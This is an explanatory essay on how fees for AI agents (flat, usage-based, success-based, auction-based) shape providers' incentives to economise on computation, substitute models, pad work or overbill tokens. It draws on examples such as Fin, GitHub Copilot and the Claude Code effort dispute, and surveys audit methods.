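# Fee structures for AI agents acting on a principal's behalf

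## The user, the provider and the problem of unseen effort

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps and chooses its own actions along the way. The user, whom economists call the principal, is the person or organisation that delegates the task and wants the result. The provider is the company that runs the agent, bears the cost of the computation and collects the fee. Clients have long had to decide how to pay lawyers, brokers and fund managers whose work they could not watch. Users of AI agents face the same decision, and providers are still experimenting with prices.

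Fin is a customer-service agent that answers questions for other businesses. When a shopper writes to an online shop about a refund, Fin replies and can issue the refund itself. It works over live chat, email, phone and messaging apps, according to Salesforce (2026), the business-software company that bought Fin's maker, formerly called Intercom. Dina (2026), in *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal*, reports that the $3.6 billion purchase closed on 10 September 2026 and brought Salesforce more than 30,000 customer companies. The company says Fin resolves 76% of queries without a human. The user is the shop, which pays for Fin. The shopper is a third party who has no contract with the provider, but whose satisfaction matters to the shop.

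Purchasing agents are newer. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI presented ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent pay for goods in the user's name. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти вирішуватимуть, що купувати* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a work laptop under 35,000 hryvnias, with good battery life and a weight of at most 1.5 kilograms. The agent searches shops' offers, discards those that do not fit, compares the rest and prepares an order. The user then sees the seller, the items, the total and the card, and confirms. Southern's *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* (2026) describes agents that can update a checkout on Shopify stores and place the order once the buyer agrees. McKay's *Amazon Tests AI Shopping Agent That Can Make Purchases from Other Retailers* reports that Amazon has tested its own agent, "Buy for Me", which shops on other brands' websites.

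Both users see the result but little of the work behind it. The laptop buyer gets a laptop and cannot tell whether the agent compared four offers or forty. The shop can read Fin's replies but cannot tell whether a stronger model would have resolved the conversations that Fin handed back to the staff.

### Seller, developer and software

The firm that sells an agent may not have developed the model inside it. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, distinguishes providers that build their own models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, from those that adapt other firms' models to a particular use, such as Decagon, Harvey and Sierra. Training a model is a large fixed cost, while the cost of running agents is incurred mostly task by task.

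Fin has moved from one group towards the other. Its core answering model was at first a version of OpenAI's GPT and later Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0, according to Fin's *The age of vertical models is here*. Anthropic says Intercom picked Claude after analysing millions of real customer conversations. The company then trained a model called Apex, though it built Apex on an openly available base model that it declines to name. OpenAI now sells results directly, which makes it both seller and developer. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that some major customers pay only when its AI completes tasks such as support conversations. When the seller and the developer are different firms, the seller is the provider that matters for fees, because it takes the user's money and decides how much computation to buy for each task.

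The software receives none of this money, and Shahidi and colleagues note that AI agents, unlike human ones, get no satisfaction from pay. Economists still sometimes model the agent as if it maximised profit. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, defend this assumption but admit that it rests partly on conflating agents with their providers. They argue that the provider's trade-off between revenue and cost will influence the agent's behaviour anyway, through design or training.

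That argument suggests that a fee works by changing what the firm gains from careful work. The agent behaves differently only once the firm changes something, such as the model, the amount of reasoning per task, the number of checks or the reward used in training. For example, when Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, got worse at complex engineering tasks, its creator, Boris Cherny, pointed to two design changes. The model now set the length of its own reasoning, and the default effort level was medium. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret this as raising the provider's profit at the user's expense. Their interpretation fits customers on a subscription better than those who pay for each unit of text, whose bills also shrink when the reasoning is shorter.

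The fee can also influence how the agent is trained. Fin's maker charges for resolved conversations, and VentureBeat reports that the company trained Apex with rewards based on real resolution outcomes. But training never ties the agent's aims exactly to the fee. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare the reward that designers specify in training to an incomplete contract. It cannot cover every case, so nobody can be sure what the finished agent is pursuing. A well-chosen fee gives the firm a reason to look for such faults and fix them, but does not guarantee that it will succeed.

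### Moral hazard and limited liability

Moral hazard arises when the party doing the work makes a choice the payer cannot observe. That choice is usually effort for a human worker, but for an AI agent it is largely about computation, such as which model to run, how long to let it reason, and whether to check the answer. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen give the example of a user who asks for a summary of medical records. The system routes the request to one of several language models. The user would want the strongest but cannot see which one was used.

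When a user hires another firm's AI agent, the incentive to shirk lies with the provider rather than the worker, because computation costs the provider money. Hadfield and Koh observe that most people dislike work, whereas designers can in principle give an AI agent a reward function that rules out shirking, so that monitoring becomes unnecessary. This is a good argument about a firm that builds agents for its own use, but a user who hires somebody else's agent does not write its reward function.

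Fin's switch to Apex shows how freely the firm can change the model behind its service. The company "quietly shipped" the new model, in its chief executive's words, and soon ran nearly all English chat and email conversations on it. VentureBeat reports that Apex costs about a fifth as much to run as the leading general models, that customers went on paying $0.99 per resolution, and that the company plans to change the base model again over time. Customers appear to have gained from the switch, since Apex resolved 73.1% of issues on the company's own benchmark, against 71.1% for GPT-5.4 and 69.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the provider both chose the model and supplied the evidence for it, and it could have used the same freedom to install one that was cheaper and worse.

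The standard model of such situations goes back to papers by Bengt Holmström in 1979 and by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1983. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, set it out as follows. (Economists call the working party "the agent"; here that party is the provider, not the software.) The provider picks one of several actions. Action *i* costs the provider *c*ᵢ and brings the user a value of *R*ᵢ on average. The user sees the outcome, which depends partly on luck, and never the action. If the fee comes to *T*ᵢ on average under that action, then

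- the provider's profit is *T*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ,
- the user's gain is *R*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ,
- and the two add up to *R*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ, the joint gain.

The fee cancels out of the sum because it only passes from one party to the other, dividing the total between them. But it also affects the size of that total indirectly, because the provider considers *T*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ when choosing what to do.

In an example from Dütting and colleagues, moderate effort costs the worker 1 and produces a result worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. High effort costs 2 and produces the result worth 7 with probability 5/6 and the result worth 1 otherwise. After subtracting the cost of effort, the expected joint gain is 3 for moderate effort and 4 for high effort. Suppose the payer offers 1 for the poorer result and 3 for the better one. The worker then nets 1 on average from moderate effort but only 2/3 from high effort, and therefore chooses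 moderate effort. Paying for the poorer result favors moderate effort because moderate effort produces that result more often. If the payer instead offers nothing for the poorer result and still 3 for the better one, the worker nets the same from both levels of effort, and chooses high effort under the usual assumption that ties are broken in the payer's favor. The payer's expected gain rises from 2 to 3.5.

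Limited liability means that the provider may receive nothing but never has to pay the user. Without it, the problem would be easy to solve, because the provider could buy the task from the user in advance, collect the full value of any success, and so weigh cost against quality as an owner would. Few firms would accept such terms, and Dütting and colleagues treat limited liability as a way to exclude trivial and unrealistic solutions. Fin's terms fit this condition, since the provider earns nothing when the agent merely passes a conversation to the shop's staff, and loses only the cost of the computation.

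### The forms of payment

A *flat fee* does not depend on how much the agent does or how well it does it. Examples are a monthly subscription and a charge per seat, meaning per employee with access. A *usage-based fee* is charged per unit of work or computation, such as actions, credits or tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that language models read and write.

A *performance fee* is any payment that depends on the measured result. The simplest kind is the *success fee*, a fixed sum for each task that counts as completed, which sellers call outcome-based pricing. A *percentage fee* is a share of the money gained, saved or transacted for the user. Many human agents, such as estate agents, charge this way. The *incentive fee* of an investment fund is usually a share of its profits. *Mixed fees* combine two or more of these forms, such as a subscription with a smaller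 payment per success. A third party may also pay the fee, as when a shop pays the provider of a purchasing agent for the sale.

A firm may charge in several ways at once. Fin's pricing page, *Get the #1 AI Agent*, lists the agent at $0.99 per outcome, seats in the company's helpdesk software from $29 a month each, and Operator, a second agent that analyses conversations and builds automations, at $0.01 per additional credit.

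### When incentives track user outcomes

A fee aligns the provider's incentives with user outcomes when the provider's most profitable choice also produces the largest combined gain for provider and user, and the user's share of that gain is at least what they could get by doing the task themselves, going to a competitor or leaving it undone. The provider must also cover its costs, or it won't offer the agent.

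Suppose a task is worth $20 to the user if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The provider can run the agent in three ways, and the user cannot see which one the provider picks.

| Run | Cost to the provider | Chance of success | Average value to the user, before the fee | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $0.50 | 60% | $12.00 | $11.50 |
| Careful | $2.00 | 90% | $18.00 | $16.00 |
| Excessive | $6.00 | 91% | $18.20 | $12.20 |

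The careful run is best. It costs $1.50 more than the cheap run and adds $6 of value on average. The excessive run costs another $4 but adds only 20 cents.

The joint gain is a better measure than what the user gets before paying because it counts wasted effort no matter who bears the cost. The excessive run gives the user more before payment, and the user would prefer it if somebody else bore the cost. But a provider that stays in business recovers its costs from its customers, so the wasted $4 comes back in the price. How to share the $16 is a separate question. If the provider collects $10 on average for careful runs, it and the user each gain $8. If it collects $18.50, the work is just as good, but the user loses 50 cents per task and would do better not to delegate. The size of a fee therefore matters as well as its form, and a success fee has to reach a certain minimum before careful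 work pays.

### How AI agents differ from human ones

The sums per task are small. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, report that Intercom priced its agent Fin at $0.99 per resolution when it expected each one to cost $1.21, and that Fin later became profitable. At that price, nobody negotiates over a single conversation, and paying a person to check each one thoroughly could easily cost more than the agent.

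Users who can't see the provider's effort on a single task can partly make up for this by looking at results over many tasks. VentureBeat reports that Fin handles more than two million conversations a week. A user can learn almost nothing from one failure, since even careful runs in the example fail one time in ten. Over a hundred similar tasks, though, cheap runs will produce about 60 successes and careful ones about 90, a difference too large to be luck. Telling a 90% success rate from 91% takes thousands of tasks. Even when a low rate is clear, the user can't tell whether the provider saved on computation or the tasks were hard. A large number of tasks also steadies the provider's income, which makes it more reasonable to assume, as the standard model does, that the provider cares only about averages. That assumption is much less reasonable for a lawyer with three cases a year.

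Fin's customers also share the same underlying system. Fin describes it as a set of nine models, with Apex 2.0 at the centre, that handles the stages of a support query from detecting the language to deciding when to call a human. A firm can copy software at negligible cost, and Hadfield and Koh point out that it can duplicate an improvement across all its agents. It can spread a cut in care in the same way. The agents' errors may also be systematic, whereas those of a thousand human agents would partly cancel out. A shop that compares its results with those of another Fin customer may therefore learn little about how much care either is getting, because both depend on the same settings.

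The last difference is that the provider of an AI agent usually posts a price that the user takes or leaves, whereas in the textbook model the principal designs the fee and the working party responds. Intercom's head of pricing, Aisling O'Reilly, says in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* that the company considered charging by seat or by usage before it settled on outcomes. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect that if a few firms come to dominate the market, only users with enough bargaining power to set their own terms will get fees tied to results. Other users depend on what providers find worthwhile to offer. In a 2026 survey of AI builders by the investment firm ICONIQ, which Rike and Buchanan cite, 23% used outcome-based pricing, up from 18% six months earlier.

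## Flat fees and the incentive to economise

Flat fees usually take the form of a subscription, a per-seat fee or a per-agent licence. GitHub (2026) charges businesses $19 a month per seat for Copilot, its programming agent. Under a per-agent licence, the buyer pays a fixed fee for each agent it uses, like a salary, however many tasks the agent handles.

Under a truly flat fee, one more task costs the user nothing and the provider bears the whole cost. Many plans have usage limits instead. Such a plan works like a true flat fee while the user is below the limit, but more like a ration for a user who regularly reaches it. If the limit counts tokens, a longer run leaves that user less allowance for other tasks, while the provider's total cost stays the same. If it counts requests, the provider still pays for every extra step within a request. Copilot's plans counted requests until June 2026,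 and GitHub says a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same.

### What the provider gains from the cheap run

If the provider charges a flat fee of $10 for the earlier task, which is worth $20 if it succeeds, it keeps $9.50 from a cheap run, $8 from a careful one and $4 from an excessive one. A $15 fee raises each figure by $5. Whatever the flat fee, the provider earns $1.50 more from the cheap run than from the careful one, so paying a higher fee doesn't buy more care. The cheap run also gives the user $6 less value on average. A doctor who receives a fixed sum per patient has a similar reason to keep appointments short.

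The provider can lose from this too. A user who expects cheap runs will pay at most $12 per task, which leaves the provider no more than $11.50. The same user would pay up to $18 if they expected careful runs, which could leave the provider $16. The provider would promise careful work at a higher price, but a user who cannot check the promise has little reason to believe it.

Cheap runs are not always the wrong choice, however. In *Who Pays for Thinking?*, Feng and Stiller (2026) measured AI services on 106 programming tasks. Each service wrote either one or eight candidate programs per task and delivered the first that passed a set of screening tests. Feng and Stiller then calculated which number a profit-seeking supplier would choose under a fixed price and under metered billing, with both set to the same average charge. For Qwen3.8 with reasoning switched off, the supplier would choose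 one candidate under the fixed price and eight under metered billing.

In one of the three repetitions, producing eight candidates instead of making a single attempt led to 19 more correct deliveries and 8 more wrong ones. The extra candidates were worth their cost if the value of a correct answer exceeded the sum of about 10 cents, 42% of the loss from a wrong answer, and three times the cost of an hour's waiting. For a job that runs overnight, this threshold is low, and the fixed price leads to too little work. For a programmer whose waiting costs $10 an hour, the threshold is about $30 even if wrong answers do no harm, and a single attempt is often better.

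These choices come from a model fitted to measured costs, not from observing suppliers. In the model, the incentive to economise also depends on who pays for the extra computation. A firm saves money by making fewer attempts if it rents computing by the hour, but not if it pays its cloud supplier a fixed fee.

### Ways to economise

A provider can save money by routing requests to a cheaper model. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) models a subscription provider that has a standard model and a slower, more expensive reasoning model. A user whose task fails can try again or give up. If users keep trying, the provider picks the model with the lower cost per success. In the $20 example, each success costs 83 cents with cheap runs ($0.50 divided by 60%) and $2.22 with careful ones, so the provider chooses cheap runs and leaves the user to resubmit the failures.

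Another way to economise is to shorten the reasoning. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning makes up a median of 94.7% of the cost of runs that use it. The share can be smaller for agents, which reread a growing history at every step. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on software-engineering tasks at different effort settings. On the tasks it solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at the lowest effort to $1.24 at the highest, of which $0.60 was for input. The number of calls to the model nearly doubled, from 14.7 to 28.4.

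A provider can therefore save almost as much by having the agent stop sooner, run fewer checks and read fewer files. Unlike a flat fee, a success fee can be set high enough to make stopping early unprofitable.

Rate limits restrict how much a user can request in a given period. These limits are visible, but Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out that users waste tokens when a limit cuts off unfinished work. Slowing the service is harder to spot. In Mahmood's model, a provider that cannot raise its subscription price gains by making users wait until they give up, if each abandoned task costs it less in future revenue than a successful one costs in computation. With the figures above, the lost revenue must be less than 83 cents per abandoned task.

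### Why users find it hard to tell

Model substitution means running a different model from the one the customer was promised. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a case of moral hazard. A seller can gain from it under a flat fee, and also under per-token pricing by charging an expensive model's rate while running a cheap one.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined whether customers could detect substitution. They trained text classifiers to distinguish the answers of four openly available models from those of quantized versions, which store the model's numbers less precisely and cost less to run. Accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance. The same kind of classifier had reached about 98% in earlier work on telling different models apart, and about 80% on telling larger models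 from smaller ones in the same series.

A statistical comparison with answers from a genuine copy of the model did better on large models, but it failed when the provider substituted the quantized version in only 20% of requests. Standard benchmarks hardly helped either, because the larger Llama 3 model scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test and its quantized version scored 77.8%. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send those to the real model.

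Scores this close also suggest that some undetectable substitutions do little harm. A loss that appears only on hard tasks is a greater risk to the user. For example, the smaller Llama 3 model's score on a mathematics test fell from 20.4% to 15.2% after quantization.

Tests that use more than the text work better. Cai and colleagues found a stronger signal in log probabilities, which record how likely the model thought each token was. But the provider must release them, and the user needs a genuine copy of the model for comparison, so the test doesn't work for proprietary models. Secure hardware can certify which model is running, and in their test it reduced total output by less than 3% when 64 requests ran at once. A provider that wanted to charge for careful work could use this hardware to make part of its promise credible. All these methods apply only when the seller has named a model.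 A seller that promises only a working agent can switch models without breaking its promise, as Fin's maker did when it replaced Claude with Apex.

Reasoning effort needs a different test, because a reseller can reduce it without changing the model. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, audited seven resellers that pass requests on to model developers. They sent each reseller the same puzzle twice, in random order, once at the effort they had paid for and once at a lower effort. If the reseller lowers the paid effort to match, either answer is equally likely to be better, because both come from the same process. If the answer at the paid effort is consistently better, the customer is getting the extra reasoning.

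Of 89 audits, 20 failed. In 9 of these, the reseller provided less reasoning effort than the customer had paid for, and in 11 it gave low-effort requests more reasoning than the customer had asked for. A reseller that charges a flat fee gains from providing too little reasoning, and one that adds a markup per token gains from providing too much. However, three of the seven resellers did both, which a single way of charging would not explain.

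The audit was impractical for 7 of the 27 models tested. Claude Fable 5.2 was one, because even at its low setting it reasons for as long as most problems require, and a single audit would have cost more than $10. The method also needs an effort setting that the customer can change, which some subscribers don't have.

### The dispute over Claude Code

On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports that many developers and heavy users complained of ignored instructions, shortcuts and mistakes. A widely shared analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at AMD, found that the agent read fewer files before editing code and more often stopped too early, which Laurenzo linked to shallower reasoning. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she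 was probably misreading part of the data, because the company had hidden the full reasoning without shortening it. Other users suspected a shortage of computing capacity, but a company spokesperson denied that Anthropic degrades its models to cope with demand.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen see a gain in profit from the lower default effort level, while Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives other reasons for it. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen, and it used a disproportionate number of tokens. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, and it made users' allowances last longer. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April and now calls it "the wrong tradeoff".

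The profit explanation fits only some customers. When customers pay per token, Anthropic loses revenue if the agent thinks less, and it also loses profit as long as its price exceeds its cost. Subscribers who stay below their limits pay the same however much the agent thinks, so Anthropic does have a motive to save computation on them. Subscribers who regularly reach their limits use most of the saved computation themselves, because they can fit more tasks into the same allowance. The loudest complaints came from heavy users, on whom Anthropic probably saved least.

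The lower default did not cause all of the decline. Anthropic also traced the complaints to two other changes. A bug introduced on 26 March kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. This made the agent forgetful and stopped the system from reusing stored input, which probably used up allowances faster. An instruction to keep replies short, added on 16 April, lowered results by 3% on one evaluation, and the company removed it four days later.

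The company may still have lowered the default to increase profit. A shorter run is both faster and cheaper, so the company's stated reason and a profit motive would each lead to the same change.

The episode also shows how much a default matters. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) models a provider that sets a price per token and a default amount of reasoning. In this model, the default affects how much reasoning takes place only if users value the convenience of not choosing. Claude Code users could change the setting, and Anthropic added notices and a selector to remind them, but most stayed on medium. Nolan reports that Pro subscribers using Claude's desktop program and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, could not change it at all.

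### The case for flat fees

Flat fees make the bill predictable, which matters when nobody can foresee how long an agent will run. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen mention a student who accidentally used up the token budget of an entire course. Under a flat fee, the provider bears the risk of such unexpected use and can average the cost over many customers. Usage limits return part of the risk to the user, who may run out of allowance halfway through a job.

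The provider also has no reason to pad the work. In the $20 example, the excessive run costs it $4 more than the careful one and brings in no extra revenue. Sun and colleagues show that such waste is common and that more effort does not always help. On a test of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at its "high" effort setting and 73 at the next one up, although each task ran only once and luck may explain the difference. Starting at the lowest effort and raising it only after a failed check did at least as well as always using the highest. A provider on a flat fee has good reason to start low but less reason to raise the effort after a failure, especially one the user would not notice.

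A flat fee also gives the provider no measure to manipulate. Because payment does not depend on the number of completed tasks, the provider gains nothing by counting a failure as a success. But the fee does not reward success either, so the incentive to do good work has to come from the customer's freedom to leave.

The customer's freedom to cancel can be enough to make the provider choose a careful run over a cheap one. A cheap run fails 40% of the time and a careful one 10%. The careful run costs $1.50 more and prevents 0.3 failures on average, so it pays for itself once each failure costs the provider more than $5 in expected future profit. If a customer is worth $500 in future profit, a failure passes that threshold when it raises the chance of cancellation by more than one percentage point. The excessive run would pay for itself only if a failure cost more than $400, so the provider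 chooses the careful run when the cost of a failure is between $5 and $400. Mahmood derives the same threshold, the difference in cost divided by the difference in success rates, for users who give up after one failure.

Renewal is a weaker incentive when quality is hard to see. If users recognise only one failure in ten, each failure they do recognise must cost the provider $50. In a contract summary, for example, an omitted clause may go unnoticed for years. Switching costs weaken the incentive too. A company that has connected an agent to its records and trained its staff to use it may put up with many failures before it leaves. Mahmood assumes that users know how the provider routes their tasks, which makes them better judges than most real customers.

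Reputation can help because customers can learn from each other's measurements. Anthropic lowered its default and reversed the change within five weeks, which suggests that complaints and the risk of losing customers had some influence. But the conditions were favourable, because programmers can test the code they receive and some of them published detailed evidence. Even so, Anthropic found the first reports hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback, and did not initially reproduce the problems in its own tests. A small shop with a customer-service agent would have a much weaker case to put to its provider.

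### From flat to metered plans

On 1 June 2026 GitHub moved Copilot from request allowances to credits based on token use, but kept monthly prices the same. The $10 plan now includes $10 of credits, which Copilot uses up at each model's published rate. Customers can buy more credits, so the plan mixes a flat fee with usage-based charges.

GitHub attributes the change to the growth of agents. Copilot began as an assistant inside a code editor and can now work through a whole codebase for hours. GitHub had absorbed much of the rising cost and called the old arrangement "no longer sustainable". According to Neowin's *It's official* (2026), the growth in use had already led GitHub to pause new sign-ups for its Pro, Pro+ and Student plans.

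GitHub's old plan gave users a reason to put as much work as possible into each request, and gave GitHub a reason to limit their use. Users who ran out of requests could continue on a cheaper model, but the new plan removes that option. GitHub expects metering to reduce the need to restrict heavy users, since they now pay for the computation they use.

Customers who had paid for a year could keep the old plan until it expired, but GitHub announced that it would raise the multipliers that determine how many requests each model uses up, so the same fee would buy less. They could also switch to a monthly plan early and receive credit for the unused months. Code completions, the short suggestions that appear as a programmer types, are still covered by the flat fee for everyone and use no credits.

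## Usage-based fees and the incentive to do too much

A usage-based fee rises with the amount of work the provider reports. Providers that bill by the token publish a price per million tokens and charge for every token the model reads or writes. Others bill by the credit, a unit they define themselves. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. Firecrawl, which sells a web research service, charged $9 for 1,000 credits and deducted one for each page it analysed. Manus, which sells a general-purpose agent, charged $19 a month for 1,900 credits, enough for two or three complex tasks. Its customers could rarely tell what a single task cost. Providers can also bill by the action, charging for each step in the agent's work, such as calling a tool, querying a database or retrying after an error.

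### What the provider gains from the excessive run

Suppose the provider in the $20 example charges its cost plus 50%.

| Run | Cost to the provider | Fee | Provider's profit | User's average gain after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $0.50 | $0.75 | $0.25 | $11.25 |
| Careful | $2.00 | $3.00 | $1.00 | $15.00 |
| Excessive | $6.00 | $9.00 | $3.00 | $9.20 |

The provider earns three times as much from the excessive run as from the careful one, so it chooses the excessive run if it considers only its profit on the task. The user then gains $9.20 on average instead of $15. Any positive percentage mark-up leads to the same choice, because the profit grows with the cost. The user may still stay with the provider, since gaining $9.20 is much better than leaving the task undone.

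A usage-based fee corrects the main fault of the flat fee. The provider now earns 75 cents more from a careful run than from a cheap one, so it has no reason to stop early.

A high bill can result from three faults. A provider does too much when it does work that costs more than it is worth. It bills for too much when it reports tokens it never used or steps it never took. It can also charge the rate of a better model than the one it ran, which is model substitution again. An accurate meter would expose a false count but would not prevent needless work, because it would record that work correctly.

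Sun and colleagues point out that an agent provider can split a job into needlessly small subtasks, let several agents exchange long messages, or call tools that contribute nothing. It can also list calls that it never made. The customer can hardly tell unnecessary work from work that was never done, because both look the same on the bill.

### Overuse in a competitive market

*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that competition only partly limits needless work, even though a rival could offer the same result for less. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a request, as opposed to the computation used to train it.

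In this model, several providers compete for the same kind of task. Provider *i* chooses a level of computation θ, which determines the average quality of its answers *q*ᵢ(θ) (expressed in money), its cost *c*ᵢ(θ) and its price *p*ᵢ(θ). The user gains *q*ᵢ(θ) − *p*ᵢ(θ) and the provider earns *p*ᵢ(θ) − *c*ᵢ(θ) on each task it wins, so the price again cancels out of their joint gain, *q*ᵢ(θ) − *c*ᵢ(θ).

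The provider always makes more profit per task by using more computation, as it does with a percentage mark-up. In the simplest version, users know what each provider offers on average, and they all choose the one that offers the best value.

The provider able to offer the best value wins every user, but it only has to beat the best value its closest rival could offer. In equilibrium, it therefore raises its computation as far as it can without offering users less than that. The weaker the rival, the more room the provider has for waste.

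Artola Velasco and colleagues give an example in which two providers both charge cost plus 25%, and each percentage point of accuracy is worth 2 cents to the user.

| Provider and level of computation | Accuracy | Cost | User's gain | Provider's profit if chosen | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1, low | 70% | $0.25 | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
| Provider 1, high | 90% | $1.00 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |
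| Provider 2, low | 50% | $0.50 | $0.38 | $0.13 | $0.50 |
| Provider 2, high | 95% | $10.00 | −$10.60 | $2.50 | −$8.10 |

Provider 2 can offer the user at most 38 cents, so Provider 1 wins at either level. It chooses the high level, which earns it 25 cents instead of 6. The user's gain falls by half, and the joint gain drops from $1.15 to 80 cents.

Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated markets with small open models to estimate the waste under more realistic conditions. They measured accuracy and token counts, took prices from public lists and assumed a 25% mark-up. In one market, nine providers answered grade-school mathematics problems with models that do not reason at length. Each could generate up to 64 candidate answers and submit the one that a scoring model rated highest. The best possible outcome was 19% better than the equilibrium. In a market of three reasoning models, the difference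 was about 0.6%.

In the simulation, providers of reasoning models had much less room for excess than a firm that controls its own agent. The simulation had no way to set how long these models reasoned, so it sorted their answers by length and treated the longer ones as a higher level of computation. This limits how far the smaller figure applies to agents, even though reasoning models are closer to what agents run on today.

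### An auction in place of a meter

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose a reverse second-price auction as a remedy. It is "reverse" because the sellers bid, and "second-price" because the payment depends on the runner-up's bid.

1. The user gives a platform a small set of sample tasks.
2. Each provider decides how much computation to use, estimates the quality it can deliver, and bids that quality together with a price.
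3. The platform gives the job to the provider whose bid offers the most value, meaning quality minus price.
4. The user pays the winner's quality minus the value of the second-best bid.

The winner's profit is then its quality, minus its cost, minus the value of the runner-up's bid. The winner cannot influence that bid, so it earns the most by maximising quality minus cost, which is the joint gain.

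In the example, both providers would choose low computation and bid at cost. Provider 1 would offer $1.15 of value and Provider 2 would offer $0.50. The user would pay $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90, and Provider 1 would earn $0.65. If Provider 1 switched to high computation, the payment would rise by $0.40, the value of the extra accuracy, but its cost would rise by $0.75.

The user would keep 50 cents, slightly less than the 55 cents they gained in the ordinary market. The auction ensures the right amount of work but gives the user only as much as the second-best provider could offer. Users do better when the providers are closely matched. In the simulated market with nine providers, users' gain rose by 29%, and computation fell from 16 candidate answers per question to 2.

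The auction also requires somebody to measure quality. In an extended version, the platform grades a sample of the winner's answers and bases the payment on the result, so a provider gains nothing by exaggerating its quality. This makes the payment a performance fee, which is only as reliable as the grading. Providers could also collude on their bids.

*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) adapts the auction to customers with thousands of similar requests. The customer sets a minimum quality. The platform first tries every provider at a preset maximum payment, then grades each answer and stops using providers whose quality is clearly below that minimum. It sends most requests to the lowest bidder among the rest, with some allowance for providers it has tested little, and bases the payment on the other providers' bids. Since the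 payment does not rise with the number of tokens, needless computation reduces the provider's profit.

Rontogiannis and colleagues simulated 70,000 requests for each of two kinds of task. On graduate-level science questions, where the two qualified providers had similar costs, customers paid 10% less than the winner's list price. On grade-school mathematics, where the winner's costs were far below those of its qualified rivals, customers paid 51% more than the winner's list price. The platform needed roughly 10,000 to 30,000 requests before it used the cheapest qualified provider most often. The platform therefore suits a firm with a large, steady workload and automatic tests better than someone who delegates an occasional task.

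### Billing for more than was done

A provider can also overstate the number of tokens, even when the customer sees the whole answer. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the word "Damascus", which a model may write as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The model's vocabulary also contains shorter pieces, down to single characters, so the same word can also consist of "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer sees "Damascus" either way and cannot tell whether the model used two tokens or four.

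Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that, among prices that add up token by token, as today's do, only one family removes the provider's motive to misreport how a text was split into tokens. If two ways of splitting the same text had different prices, a provider whose model produced the cheaper split would gain by reporting the more expensive one. The price must therefore depend only on the text. One possible split is into single characters, so every other split must cost the same as those characters added together. If all characters have the same price, the fee is that price times the number of characters.

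They also measured how much a dishonest provider could overcharge under per-token prices. For a small open model, Llama-3.2-1B, the overcharge reached 11.2%, 1.8% or 0.28% of tokens, depending on how strictly the model's settings excluded unlikely tokens. These figures assume settings that produce unusually varied text, as in creative writing, and a provider that must disclose the probability of each token, which would make an implausible split look suspicious. A provider that discloses nothing could overcharge by more.

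An honest provider that charges by the character could keep the same average margin, but it would lose money on some answers because its costs still depend on tokens. This would happen especially in languages other than English, where tokens tend to be shorter. With an average margin of 20%, about 92% of the Llama model's answers remained profitable. Charging by the character also doesn't stop a provider from making its answers longer.

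Many providers charge for every token of a model's reasoning but show the customer only a summary of it, or nothing at all. They have a legitimate reason to hide the full text, which competitors could use to copy the model. Sun and colleagues found that four OpenAI models available in 2025 produced between 25 and 46 reasoning tokens for every token of the answer. At those ratios, more than 95% of the output tokens on the bill are hidden from the customer.

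A customer cannot infer the right number of tokens from a task's difficulty. Sun and colleagues trained simple neural networks to predict the length of another model's reasoning, and fewer than 30% of the predictions came within 25% of the true length.

### What an auditor needs

An outside auditor with access to the model can check the token count billed for visible text. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025) propose a test in which the auditor sends the provider a series of requests. For each answer, the auditor uses the model's own probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would need on average to write exactly that text, then subtracts this estimate from the number billed. If the provider is honest, the differences cancel out over time. If they keep adding up, the auditor eventually has enough evidence to raise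 an alarm.

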